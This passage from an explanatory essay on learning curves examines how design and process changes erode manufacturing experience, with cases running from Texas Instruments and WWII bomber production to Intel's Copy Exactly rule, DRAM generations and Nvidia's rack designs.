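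But TI also sold a watch with LCD hands, from 1978 until it left the business. And the better display didn't guarantee success. Intel bought Microma, an LCD watch pioneer, in 1972 and also failed in watches. Intel's founder Gordon Moore kept wearing his Microma watch, which he called a "$15 million mistake", as a warning against buying businesses outside the company's field.

Two other causes seem at least as important as the display. Watches turned out to be a fashion market, where established watchmakers had an advantage over electronics companies. Production also moved to Asia, where makers could cut labour costs to a quarter or less, according to *The Active Matrix*. On an 80% curve, a factory must double its output more than six times to cut its labour per watch that far, and a competitor could get the same saving by moving.

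### Home computers

TI's largest losses came from home computers. Its first model, the 99/4, cost more than $1,000. According to Time, that was too expensive for most families, while enthusiasts found the machine too simple. TI released a revised version, the 99/4A, and cut its price repeatedly, but this time it was competing with Commodore, which was just as willing to cut prices.

Creative Computing (1984) describes the last stages. TI lowered its dealer price by $48, which brought the retail price to about $150. In April 1983 Commodore cut its accessory and software prices so that dealers could advertise the VIC-20 computer for under $100 in a bundle. TI used price cuts and rebates to get the 99/4A below $100 as well. But the VIC-20 was much cheaper to produce, and TI's design could not support such low prices.

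Electronic Business' *Gunfight At High Noon* (1983) reports that TI's home-computer group lost $183 million in the second quarter of 1983, giving the company its first quarterly loss. StrategyU puts the loss at $400 million over two quarters of that year. TI gave up the business. According to *A Computer for Every Home?* (2013), Commodore sold more computers in 1983 than any two of its rivals combined and reached $1 billion in sales.

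This is the clearest case of a rival's design beating TI, although the VIC-20's advantage was its low production cost. Suppose one computer costs 40% less to build than another at equal experience. On an 80% curve, the maker of the more expensive one needs almost five times as much experience to match that cost. TI would probably have done better to design a computer that cost less to build before it cut the price so far, even if it lost some production experience by changing.

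TI's wider troubles had other causes. Its profits fell 55% in the first nine months of 1981, but Time attributes much of the pressure on its chip business to a recession, falling demand and too much capacity across the industry. TI also made poor product choices, such as a line of small business computers that did not use the popular CP/M operating system.

TI had also kept innovating. Time judged its research unsurpassed. It had invented a talking chip for children's toys, and it had spent more than $50 million developing bubble memory, a new way to store data, before abandoning it. The pursuit of low cost seems to have harmed TI's research less than Abernathy and Wayne warned it would. TI's failures came more often from choosing products that customers would not buy at a price that covered the cost.

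### Jets, mainframes and picture tubes

Abernathy and Wayne's 1974 article appeared before TI's watches and home computers, and its shorter cases come from other industries. Douglas Aircraft planned its jet airliners assuming that costs would fall along the usual learning curve. Repeated modifications to the jets upset that plan, and shortages of skilled labour and engines during the Vietnam War also hurt the company. Douglas ran into financial trouble and merged with McDonnell in 1967.

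IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964, replaced most of the company's existing products. Abernathy and Wayne used its production delays to show that even a capable manufacturer can struggle when it changes so much at once. But some of the worst delays were in the operating system and were unrelated to factory experience. The System/360 became one of the most successful products in computing, so the change was worth the disruption.

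Television picture tubes are a better example of costs rising after a design change and then falling again. The average price fell from $34 to $8 while the tubes were black-and-white. After colour tubes arrived, it rose to $51 by 1966 and then began to fall again.

Colour tubes were harder to build, so the jump in price does not measure how much learning the makers lost. The usual design had three electron guns instead of one, and a perforated metal mask that directed each beam to the right dots on the screen. If colour tubes had been no harder to build, even a complete loss of experience would have returned the price only to $34.

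If prices followed costs and the tubes were on an 80% curve, the three prices are consistent with almost any carry-over of experience from black-and-white to colour tubes. If a colour tube cost 1.5 times as much as a black-and-white one at equal experience, the makers were back where they had been when black-and-white tubes cost $34. If it cost three times as much, about a tenth of their experience had carried over. At five times, nearly half had, and at 6.4 times, all of it had.

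Colour sets had also been on sale since 1954, so the colour tubes made in 1966 were far from the makers' first. An average price can rise simply because more buyers choose the expensive product, even while the cost of each kind of tube falls.

### Two ways to keep changing the product

Abernathy and Wayne suggested two ways for a company to lower its costs without losing the ability to innovate. One is to make major changes periodically and concentrate on cutting costs in between. The company then pays for retooling and relearning only once per product generation, and can recover the expense over a long production run.

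The interval is hard to choose. If it is too short, the company replaces each product before recovering the cost of introducing it. If it is too long, a rival may bring out something better while the company is still cutting costs, as happened to Ford. The company also has to keep paying its designers and process engineers during the cost-cutting years, when cutting them looks like an easy way to save money, as it did at Ford.

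The other remedy is to make old and new products in separate plants. The old plant runs as before, while the new one can use flexible equipment and more skilled workers until the design stabilizes. This avoids an abrupt shutdown like Ford's in 1927, because the company can keep selling the old product while it learns to make the new one.

But the company has to pay for two sets of buildings, equipment and managers, and its experience is split between two plants. If two products are so similar that everything learned on one also helps with the other, a plant on an 80% curve that has made 1,000 units of the two combined has unit costs 20% lower than either of two separate plants that have made 500 each. Separation therefore makes most sense when little experience would carry over between the products.

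### The defence and BCG's revision

The strategy worked well for Black & Decker. According to StrategyU, the company cut the price of its quarter-inch drill from $15.98 in 1963 to $7.99 in 1970. A circular saw that sold about 50,000 a year at $30 to $35 sold 600,000 at $19.95. Company sales rose from just over $100 million in 1964 to more than $500 million in 1974. Black & Decker set the launch price of its Workmate workbench according to what it expected the bench to cost to produce later. The tool maker Stanley repeatedly calculated the production cost and concluded that nobody could make money at that price.

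Power tools suited the strategy because buyers wanted much the same things from a drill in 1970 as in 1963. Lower prices also attracted many new customers, so output could double quickly.

Some of the strategy's failures had nothing to do with design changes. In 1972 DuPont decided to invest $410 million over seven years to dominate the market for titanium dioxide, a white pigment. By 1979 the industry was using only 64% of its capacity, down from 88%, and DuPont's return on sales had halved. Ghemawat also notes that rivals can copy what a leader has learned, and that if several companies pursue the largest share, they can end up in a stalemate.

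In *The Application and Misapplication of the Experience Curve* (1984), Henderson argued that the curve was still valid and had lost credibility because managers had misunderstood and misapplied it. He had written in 1968 that the savings were "not necessarily automatic" and depended on competent managers. In *The History of Progress Functions as a Managerial Technology*, Dutton, Thomas and Butler partly support him, finding that applied researchers had often ignored conditions that the leading theoretical studies stressed.

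This defence is reasonable for the experience curve but less convincing for the strategy built on it. BCG had also said that a company should hold its market share "at all costs" as long as growth exceeded the expected rate of return, so a manager who entered a price war on that advice had not obviously misread it.

In 2013 BCG revised the idea. It called the ability to make existing products more cheaply "experience in fulfilling demand", and argued that most companies also needed "experience in shaping demand", the ability to create successful new products. It drew this second kind as a series of jumps from one experience curve to the next. A company could overcome a disadvantage in one product generation by starting early on the next.

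BCG advised companies to separate developing new products from producing existing ones, and to plan when to retire each product. Abernathy and Wayne's second remedy, proposed nearly forty years earlier, was similar. One of BCG's examples was ARM, which designs low-power processors and leaves production to its partners, so it can concentrate on new designs while they accumulate the manufacturing experience.

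Another of BCG's examples shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of experience. As evidence of experience in fulfilling demand, BCG cited hard disks, whose cost per gigabyte fell from $80,000 in 1984 to $6 in 2001, or by about 50% per doubling. But much of that saving came from new designs, because disk makers had replaced the 1984 drive many times with drives that stored far more data.

BCG also did not estimate how much experience a company keeps when it moves to a new product, so companies cannot use its revision to judge how often they can launch new products and still have low costs.

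## American bombers in the Second World War

In the Second World War, the US Army needed thousands of bombers, and it had to keep changing their design because combat kept exposing weaknesses in their guns, armour and range. It could not choose between volume and design changes the way a company can often choose between competing on low cost and competing on new products.

Aircraft makers first asked the government to freeze its designs, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. The Army hoped for a while to build its expansion around a few proven models. But it was fighting in deserts, in the Arctic and over the Pacific, and each theatre needed different equipment. Factories nevertheless built more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, nearly 16 times as many as in 1940, and the labour needed to build each one fell steeply.

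### Ford's plant at Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build bombers the way carmakers built cars. It made the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined heavy bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. According to Assembly Magazine, a B-24 had 450,000 parts, compared with about 15,000 in a car of the time.

Ford divided the aircraft into roughly seventy subassemblies and joined them on a moving line. Mishina describes the plant's permanent steel dies, complex machine tools and heavy fixtures to hold parts in position. Much of the knowledge of how to build the bomber was in this equipment, so running the plant took little thought once the equipment was right. But as with the Model T, the equipment suited only one design, and The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* says that each modification required slow, expensive updates to the line. Sceptics in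 the aircraft industry had predicted this problem before the plant opened.

The first B-24 came off the line at Willow Run on 1 October 1942, and the plant had assembled only 56 by the end of December, according to Assembly Magazine. Critics called the plant "Will it Run?" The following February, members of a Senate committee investigated it and blamed the slow production on design changes and a shortage of workers. According to the Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), more than 10,000 employees had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces.

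The official history adds that Ford struggled to adapt car-making methods to airframes and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had first sought. The Army imposed changes on those companies too, but most started production sooner. This suggests that Ford's specialised equipment made each change more disruptive, although the other companies also had more experience with aircraft.

By March 1944, Ford's Willow Run plant was making 14 bombers a day, according to Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned*, because Ford had divided the work into smaller portions and redesigned the bomber to make it easier to manufacture. Some design changes therefore helped Ford's production, while others delayed it. The plant produced 5,476 B-24s in 1944 and 1945, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

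Reliable figures for Willow Run's labour per aircraft are harder to find. The official history gives none for Ford, though it reports that hours per aircraft at Consolidated's own B-24 plant in San Diego fell from 24,800 in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. Sinclair (2021), in *WWII Weapons cost, mostly aircraft*, an online compilation of archive figures, says that Willow Run's extra tooling saved labour but that its bombers cost about the same as others, partly because of frequent design changes. Sinclair gives no breakdown to support this, but if it is right, the cost of the changes and the tooling offset what Ford saved on labour.

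### Block changes and modification centres

Manufacturers and the Army found two ways to keep changing aircraft without constantly disrupting the assembly lines. One was to introduce changes in blocks. Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* describes a block as a group of identical aircraft, perhaps 25, with a record of their equipment. Engineers could save up changes while the factory built one block and introduce them together in the next.

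Under this system, a larger block let the line run faster but made new design changes wait longer. The wait also depended on the rate of production. Boeing, which built the four-engined B-17 Flying Fortress bomber, raised its usual block from 100 aircraft to 200. At its July 1942 rate, 100 aircraft took a month to build, while at its peak rate in March 1944, 200 took just over two weeks. A faster factory can therefore build more identical aircraft between changes and still change the design more often.

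Some changes were too urgent to wait for the next block, and others suited only one theatre. The Army made these changes at modification centres, separate sites where workers altered finished aircraft. They added guns, armour, radios or fuel tanks, and fitted protection against sand or cold. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) calls the factory's product under this arrangement a "semi-frozen design".

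The first modification centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. The Army eventually used 28, though never all at once, and the government spent $100 million on 21 of them. That was only about 0.2% of the $45 billion aircraft programme, but the centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Two large depots in Europe, with some 28,000 men, also devoted most of their resources to modifications.

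Estimates of the labour per aircraft differ widely. The official history gives a range of a dozen hours to many hundred, with heavy bombers needing the most. Warbirds and Airshows says that a centre often spent as many hours on an aircraft as the factory had. Staffing figures suggest that this was unusual, because the five leading airframe companies alone employed more than 500,000 people at the end of 1943, over ten times the centres' peak workforce.

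Before sending a standard model to a particular theatre, modification centres sometimes had to remove equipment the factory had just installed. The Army accepted this waste because putting all the changes on the assembly lines would have delayed production too much. It started moving more of the modifications back to the factories only in the summer of 1944, when it was confident of getting enough aircraft.

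### How Boeing cut the labour in a B-17

Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle provides a much better record of what happened to labour while a design kept changing. Mishina studied the plant using a detailed report that the Army's Air Materiel Command compiled in 1946. The monthly data cover the direct labour of Boeing and its subcontractors from September 1941 to December 1944.

The first five B-17s in the data took an average of 142,837 hours each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316, a fall of 89%. A simple learning curve fitted to the data has a progress ratio of about 72%. These hours exclude work at the modification centres, so they understate the labour in a bomber ready for combat. But even if every bomber had eventually needed as many hours at a centre as in the factory, total hours per bomber would still have fallen by nearly four-fifths.

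Over the whole production run, Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes, or about 35 a month: 155 to the B-17E, 760 to the B-17F and 634 to the B-17G. Few made the aircraft easier to build. Most were requested from the battlefield, and the extra guns probably made later bombers harder to assemble.

Mishina found that neither more skilled workers nor new equipment could explain the fall in hours. Many of the plant's skilled workers enlisted or became supervisors. By early 1944 Boeing employed 16,000 women, most of whom had done factory work for only a year or two. Boeing had made 96% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1942, and the plant went on to build 362 bombers a month with equipment meant for 75.

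The main improvement was in how work moved through the factory. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 in 1944. With better templates and clearer procedures, parts fitted the first time, so assemblers spent less time correcting them. Managers also divided the aircraft into smaller subassemblies, which let more people work on it at once without getting in each other's way. Mishina concludes that the managers who coordinated production did most of the learning.

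Like Ford's idea of moving the work past the workers, this kind of knowledge should survive many design changes. Labor hours kept falling as Boeing moved from the B-17E to the F and then the G, so most of the learning evidently carried over.

But the three models were very similar. Boeing had frozen the basic design with the B-17E and classed all three internally as one model. The earlier change from the B-17D to the B-17E was much larger. It enlarged the rear fuselage and made about 75% of the tools obsolete. Mishina's data on hours begin with the B-17E, so they cannot show how much experience remained useful after that change. Boeing later put mass production of its new B-29 bomber in other plants and sent some of its experienced staff there, much as Abernathy and Wayne would recommend thirty years later.

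Boeing's approach also compares well with Ford's. The Seattle plant was open and flexible, and cranes carried sections of aircraft between holding frames. It reached 100 bombers a month before Willow Run had finished its first. It peaked at 362 in March 1944, about as many as Willow Run would build in 26 working days at 14 a day. Strategos reports that Ford later reached 25 a day. Boeing had a head start because it had designed the bomber it was building, but Ford's heavier tooling brought no clear advantage in output until late in the war.

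### Learning by stretching

After the peak, Boeing cut B-17 production and began converting the plant for the B-29. Hours per B-17 rose to 21,357 by December 1944, whereas an ordinary learning curve predicts that they would keep falling as cumulative output grew.

Mishina got a better fit by measuring experience as the highest monthly output the plant had yet reached, and called the effect "learning by stretching". In this model, doubling that record cuts hours by about 30%, and doubling the current rate of output cuts them by a further 17%. Once the model includes the record, cumulative output explains almost nothing more. If this is right, a factory learns little from repeating a fixed design unless it also has to build faster.

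In a published comment on the study, the economist Ross Thomson questioned whether record output caused the learning. Managers may have found better methods first, which then made record output possible. Thomson also attributes much of the improvement before mid-1942 to new equipment and the economies of larger production. Mishina acknowledges that the evidence comes from one plant, and that the disruption of converting it to the B-29 might have hidden continued learning.

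### Separating experience from time

The B-17 data are unusual because output rose and then fell. In most industries output grows fairly smoothly, which makes it hard to tell whether costs fall because of experience or would have fallen over time anyway. Better machine tools, materials or methods from other industries can make a factory more efficient regardless of how many units it has built.

Suppose that both matter:

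unit cost = a × Q^(−b) × e^(−gt)

This is the ordinary learning curve with one new term, in which g is the rate at which cost falls over time t regardless of output. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate r, cost falls at the rate br + g. The data show this total rate, but not how much of it comes from cumulative output and how much from time.

For example, if cumulative output doubles every year and cost falls by 20% a year, an 80% learning curve and a 20% annual decline unrelated to experience both fit the data perfectly. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested experience curves and time trends on data for 51 products and technologies. The two methods forecast costs about equally well, because cumulative output usually grew smoothly.

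If a company redesigns its product and only a tenth of its experience carries over, its unit cost rises by about 110% on an 80% learning curve, assuming experience caused all of the past fall in cost. If half of that fall was due to time, the rise is only about 45%.

Lower prices can also make experience seem more important than it is, because they increase demand. Suppose costs fall by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, and demand grows by 10% a year, half of it because the product is getting cheaper. Once cumulative output is also growing by 10% a year, the data fit a learning curve with a progress ratio of about 71%, even though experience has had no effect.

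### Wartime demand as a natural experiment

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American war production to avoid both problems. The military ordered weapons mainly because it needed them, whether or not they had become cheaper. Orders also surged, levelled off and fell, so cumulative output did not rise in step with time.

Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. The opposite happened at Boeing. Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's rejection of cumulative output does not hold across their wider data.

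They estimated how much costs changed as cumulative output grew, while allowing for a steady trend over time. They used three sets of data: labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles; unit costs for individual military products; and contract prices for branches of the War Department.

| Data | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of cumulative output, after allowing for time | Share of fall credited to experience |
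|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 0.8% | 7% | 46% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally, but the exact split is uncertain. When they analysed the level of labour hours instead of its monthly changes, the time trend shrank from 2.2% a month to 0.4%, so experience would explain much more of the fall. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappeared when they allowed each branch its own time trend, though the margin of error was wide.

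"Experience" in these estimates also includes anything else that grew with a product's output, such as research to improve it. The figures therefore do not show how much workers gained from repeating the same tasks.

### How much the freeze contributed

The wartime record suggests that costs can fall even while a design is changing. The labor hours needed to build a B-17 fell by nearly nine-tenths while Boeing made well over a thousand changes. Manufacturers kept the basic airframe stable and the details fixed within each production block. This probably helped, and the Army thought it worth employing tens of thousands of people elsewhere to keep changes off the assembly lines. But nobody built a comparable bomber without any changes, so it is unclear how much faster hours would have fallen with a fixed design.

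Lafond and colleagues consider design changes a limited problem for their estimates because they regard most wartime production as mass production of fixed designs. They acknowledge that this makes the results less applicable to products that go through successive designs. Their estimates show that experience lowers costs when the basic design is fairly stable, but not how much of that benefit would remain after a complete redesign.

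They also attribute between a third and 60% of the fall in costs to time rather than to experience with a particular product. A redesign threatens these savings less because a better rivet gun, for example, is just as useful on a new wing.

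## Memory chips and Intel's rule of copying a process exactly

Chip makers replace their products much more often than Ford or Boeing did. Between 1974 and 1992, makers of memory chips went through seven generations, from the 4K chip, which stored about 4,000 bits, to the 16M chip, which stored about 16 million. Each generation held four times as much as the one before, and a typical product cycle lasted three to five years. Even with these frequent design changes, the cost of storing a bit has fallen faster than the cost of almost anything else people make, which suggests that some of the experience gained on earlier chips carried over to new ones.

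A chip maker can change a chip's design or the process used to make it. Much of what a factory's staff learn concerns the process. Intel, the American processor maker, based its manufacturing strategy on keeping the process unchanged until a new factory was running well.

### Yield

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same circuit. They build up the circuits layer by layer, test them, and throw away the ones that don't work. Yield is the share of chips good enough to sell. The cost of a good chip is the cost of making one chip, working or not, divided by the yield.

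*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be flawed early in a chip's production, while an experienced factory can get this below 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a good chip by 89%, even if processing a wafer costs as much as before. The paper also cites an estimate that yield accounted for about 80% of the cost of making a 64K memory chip in 1982, as you would expect if four in five chips were failing.

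Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs rather than incidentally from production volume.

A small change can undo much of that work, because a chip has to survive every step of the process. If there are 300 steps and 99.9% of chips survive each one, the yield is 74%. If the survival rate at each step drops to 99.5%, the yield falls to 22%.

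The steps also affect one another, so a change that improves one can cause faults in another. As circuits shrank, chip makers found that even air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water affected their results. In one case, the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect.

### Copy Exactly

Chip makers usually develop a process in one factory and then transfer it to others for volume production. Engineers at the receiving factory used to treat the transfer as a chance to make improvements. They bought newer equipment, sometimes from a different supplier, and changed settings to suit their own methods. This was manageable while processes were simple and engineers had few variables to check when something went wrong.

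Uncontrolled engineering changes became a problem for Intel with its 1.0-micron process, named after the size of the features on the chip (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). Gasser (1998), an Intel engineer, reviewed that process and concluded that "uncontrolled engineering innovation" can limit output while a factory takes over a new technology. Some loss is likely in any transfer because, as Hatch and Mowery point out, part of what engineers learn applies only to the factory where they developed the process.

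Around 1991 Intel introduced a rule called Copy Exactly to reduce this loss. A volume factory had to reproduce everything at the development factory that might affect the process, including the equipment, its settings, and even the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers could deviate only if an exact copy was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. When a measurement at the new factory didn't match, they had to find the cause. They couldn't compensate by adjusting another setting, because that might upset something nobody was measuring.

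Intel still allowed improvements. An engineer at a new factory could propose one, but Intel introduced it at the development factory and the volume factories at the same time. Once a factory had reached high volume with good yields, its own engineers could take the lead in changing the process.

Keeping the factories alike also meant that an improvement found at one would work at the others, so they could pool their experience.

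*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) compares Intel's ramp-ups with and without the rule. Without the rule, on the 1.0-micron process, yields at the volume factories fell behind those at the development factory. Two of the volume factories had made many changes and needed several months to catch up, so each factory was in effect repeating the same learning curve alone. Intel copied the 0.5-micron process exactly, and two new factories matched the development factory's yields from the start. All three then improved together.

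This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and Intel's factories were also coordinating more closely in those years. Better coordination alone is unlikely to explain the later success, though. Intel had already set up joint committees for the 0.8-micron process that came in between, yet a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months and yields took about a year to match. Intel was still using the method a decade after introducing it, when Gasser (2001) reported matching yields for a 0.13-micron process on two sizes of wafer.

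The rule's main drawback was that Intel had to equip its volume factories with the same machines the development factory had used, even if suppliers had since brought out better ones. Terwiesch and Xu quote the marketing director of an equipment supplier, who said that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business".

In 2003 Intel planned to reuse much of its lithography equipment, which projects circuit patterns onto wafers, when it moved from 90-nanometre to 65-nanometre (0.065-micron) chips. It expected this to lower costs and provide "a mature tool set" for the ramp-up in production. The chip and much of the process changed, but experience with the machines could carry over.

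Most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly and still chose to change their processes faster. The rule didn't guarantee a good ramp-up. Terwiesch and Xu note that Intel had trouble raising yields on a 0.18-micron version of its Pentium processor, while AMD ramped up its competing K7 well enough to take some of the most profitable part of the market.

### When a freeze is worthwhile

Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model of a factory, from the start of production to the end of the product's life, to work out when a company should freeze a process. The model describes the factory at any moment with two quantities. One is knowledge, meaning how well the factory can carry out its current process, and the other is how far it has improved the process itself.

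They compare this to learning the piano. A pianist gets better at a piece by practicing it. Moving on to a harder piece raises what the pianist can eventually achieve, but the first attempts sound bad.

In the model, knowledge grows with learning effort and shrinks with process change:

rate of growth of knowledge = α × learning effort − β × process change

Here α measures how quickly effort produces knowledge, and β measures how much knowledge each unit of change makes obsolete. Yield rises with knowledge, but by less and less as it approaches 100%. Process change lowers the cost of making a chip, again by less each time. The two effects meet in the cost of a good chip:

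cost of a good chip = cost of making a chip ÷ yield

A change to the process therefore lowers the numerator of this fraction permanently and the denominator until the factory has relearned. At each moment, the company chooses how much to produce, how much effort to put into learning and how much to change the process, aiming to maximize total profit over the product's life. Learning and process changes both cost money, and rushing either one costs disproportionately more.

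One surprising result is that a company can do best by delaying even a free change. To see why, suppose a chip costs 10 to make, and a free change would cut this to 9 but make some of the factory's knowledge obsolete. A common assumption is that halving the share of flawed chips takes about the same effort each time. If so, losing a given amount of knowledge always raises that share by the same proportion, say a quarter.

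| When the factory makes the change | Flawed chips before and after | Cost of a good chip before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Early, with low yield | 60%, then 75% | 25, then 36 |
| Late, with high yield | 8%, then 10% | 10.9, then 10 |

The same change raises the cost of a good chip by 44% if the factory adopts it early but lowers that cost by 8% if the factory waits. By waiting, the factory gives up a small saving on each chip in the meantime but avoids a much larger loss.

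The best policy in the model is to make no changes until knowledge reaches a threshold. The threshold rises as the factory makes more changes, because later changes save less. Effort on learning starts high and declines over the product's life.

Terwiesch and Xu prove that a factory should start changing its process later if it begins with less knowledge, and should change it less if each change is more disruptive. In their numerical examples, three other conditions favour freezing the process. If learning is hard, the factory takes longer to recover from each change. If the product will sell for only a short time, early sales matter more, so even a brief drop in yield is expensive. If demand climbs steeply, low yields reduce sales just when the company could sell the most.

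The condition about hard learning has the weakest support of these. In the general model, easier learning can lead to either more or less process change, so the result may depend on the formulas used in the example.

In the model, shorter product lives make freezing the process more attractive, because the company has less time to earn back the cost of a change. This answers a common criticism of Copy Exactly from suppliers and industry observers, who had argued that shorter product lives made the rule outdated.

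In the base example, the factory increases its rate of change for the first three units of time, then reduces it to zero by the end of the product's life. When Terwiesch and Xu lower the starting knowledge to 2 on the model's scale, the factory makes no changes for the first two units of time and invests heavily in learning instead. The time units don't correspond to weeks or months, so a manager cannot use the example to decide how long to wait.

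The best policy is different in a pilot plant, a small factory for developing a process before volume production. Low yields there lose no sales, so what matters is the yield and cost the process has reached by launch. The company should learn and change the process at a constant rate, with no freeze, because a steady pace costs less than rushing. It should launch when a little more development would be worth less than the sales lost to the delay. Learning before doing, which Gary Pisano has studied among drug makers, lets a company change its process where the disruption costs little.

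This fits Intel's practice of applying Copy Exactly when it transferred a process to volume production, but not while it was still developing the process.

Terwiesch and Xu's model covers changes to the process while the product stays the same. They say that a similar analysis applies to product changes, which allow higher prices rather than lower costs, but they don't carry it out. They assume that change destroys knowledge but don't measure how much. Data on memory chips give a better idea of how much knowledge a factory loses when the product changes.

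### Carry-over between generations of memory chips

Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the chips that computers use for working memory. They had data on quarterly shipments for 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, but not on costs. So they inferred costs from market prices and each company's share of sales, using an economic model in which companies with lower costs sell more.

On average, costs fell by about 20% for each doubling of experience, with estimates for individual types of chip ranging from 10% to 27%. Companies also learned from one another. A company learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made, but its rivals together made so many more chips that they contributed more to its experience in total.

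To estimate carry-over, Irwin and Klenow counted each chip of the previous generation as a fraction of a new one and looked for the fraction that best fitted the data.

| New chip | Estimated carry-over from the previous chip |
|---|---|
| 16K | 0.36 |
| 16K, 5-volt version | about 0 |
| 64K | 0.31, but too uncertain to rule out 0 |
| 256K | about 0 |
| 1M | 0.13 |
| 4M | about 0 |
| 16M | about 0 |

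Five of the seven carry-over estimates were statistically significant, but three of those were too close to zero to matter in practice. Carry-over was economically important only from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M chips.

The entry and exit of companies also suggest that experience with earlier chips was of limited value. Seven companies that had never made DRAMs entered the market with the 64K chip, while five others left. Irwin and Klenow cite one explanation, which is that each chip needs its own process and its own photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. Improving the masks often raises yield substantially, but those improvements help little with a chip that has a different pattern.

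Carry-over was probably not so low. The 5-volt chip stored exactly as much as the 16K chip before it, and experience with one is unlikely to have been worthless for the other.

The two larger estimates are also uncertain. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for carry-over, their estimated learning rate rose from 29% to 44% for the 16K chip and from 18% to 35% for the 1M chip. A company that starts with some experience doubles it fewer times, so the same fall in cost implies a steeper curve. The data may not be good enough to distinguish a large head start with fast learning from a small one with slower learning.

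The method would also tend to miss knowledge that all the companies shared. If every company starts a new generation with better machines and more capable engineers than it had for the last one, initial costs fall across the industry. None of that improvement would count as carry-over in these estimates, because it doesn't depend on how many old chips a particular company made.

Results for other chips differ. Gruber's *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (1998) found that learning between generations was "pervasive" for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. The 20% learning rate is also open to question, because *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM makers, found lower learning effects after accounting for companies that made several products at once.

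Even if no experience had carried over between generations, memory would have kept getting cheaper, because each generation of chips stored four times as much as the last. Suppose a new chip costs as much to make as the old one did at the same level of experience, so each bit costs a quarter as much. If a company has made a million old chips on an 80% learning curve and then loses all its experience, it needs to make only about 13,500 new chips before they are cheaper per bit than the old ones had become. New generations also require expensive new equipment, so the real break-even point comes later.

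The same reasoning explains why chip makers avoid small process changes during a ramp-up but replace the whole product every few years. A change that saves a few per cent may not be worth a drop in yield, but a new generation can cut the cost per bit by 75%.

### Nvidia's yearly generations

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, now introduces new chips about once a year. It sells many of them in racks the size of a large refrigerator, each with 72 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computing. Other companies assemble these racks, so many suppliers have to learn each new design at the same time.

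Nvidia's GB200 put new Blackwell chips in a new rack. Each rack used about 125 kilowatts, compared with 12 to 20 for racks in most data centres. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* lists overheating, water leaks and complicated circuit boards among the problems during the ramp-up, but describes most of them as minor and attributes the main shortfall in shipments to the design of the chips. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* said Nvidia had not given its suppliers enough time to prepare.

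Nvidia was more cautious with the next version, the GB300. It had planned a new board layout called Cordelia, but went back to the GB200's layout, Bianca, after two suppliers reported problems installing Cordelia. Nvidia said in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the GB300 would keep the GB200's architecture, physical footprint, and electrical and mechanical specifications. This would let customers move to the new system "while maintaining high yields". The GPUs still changed, with 50% more high-speed memory.

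Reusing the board significantly shortened suppliers' learning curve, according to trade reports summarised in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI servers now in production*. Tom's Hardware's *Large scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* notes that server makers reported no significant hurdles to the trade press. However, the older layout doesn't let customers replace GPUs individually, a useful feature that Nvidia gave up by reusing the board.

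In 2026 Nvidia replaced both its GPUs and its central processors with the Vera Rubin generation. It kept its basic rack, Oberon, which *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (ServerNews, 2026) identifies as the one used for Blackwell. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, by Nvidia's own figures, the new system processes a million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models work with) for about a tenth of what it costs on the GB200. This is the customer's cost of using the rack, not Nvidia's cost of making it. A gain that large would make the new chips worth buying even if relearning made the first racks considerably more expensive to build.

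The first Vera Rubin racks shipped in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which Nvidia's managers called the fastest product ramp in the company's history, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month by the start of December.

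The familiar rack may have helped, but we can't tell how much from these figures, because revenue also depends on price and demand, and suppliers had become more experienced with liquid cooling. It is also unclear whether Vera Rubin was faster when measured in racks, since DIGITIMES reported in May 2025 that large cloud companies were installing nearly 1,000 Blackwell racks a week. The best evidence of carry-over would be what a rack costs to make and how many racks fail their tests, but the public figures include neither.

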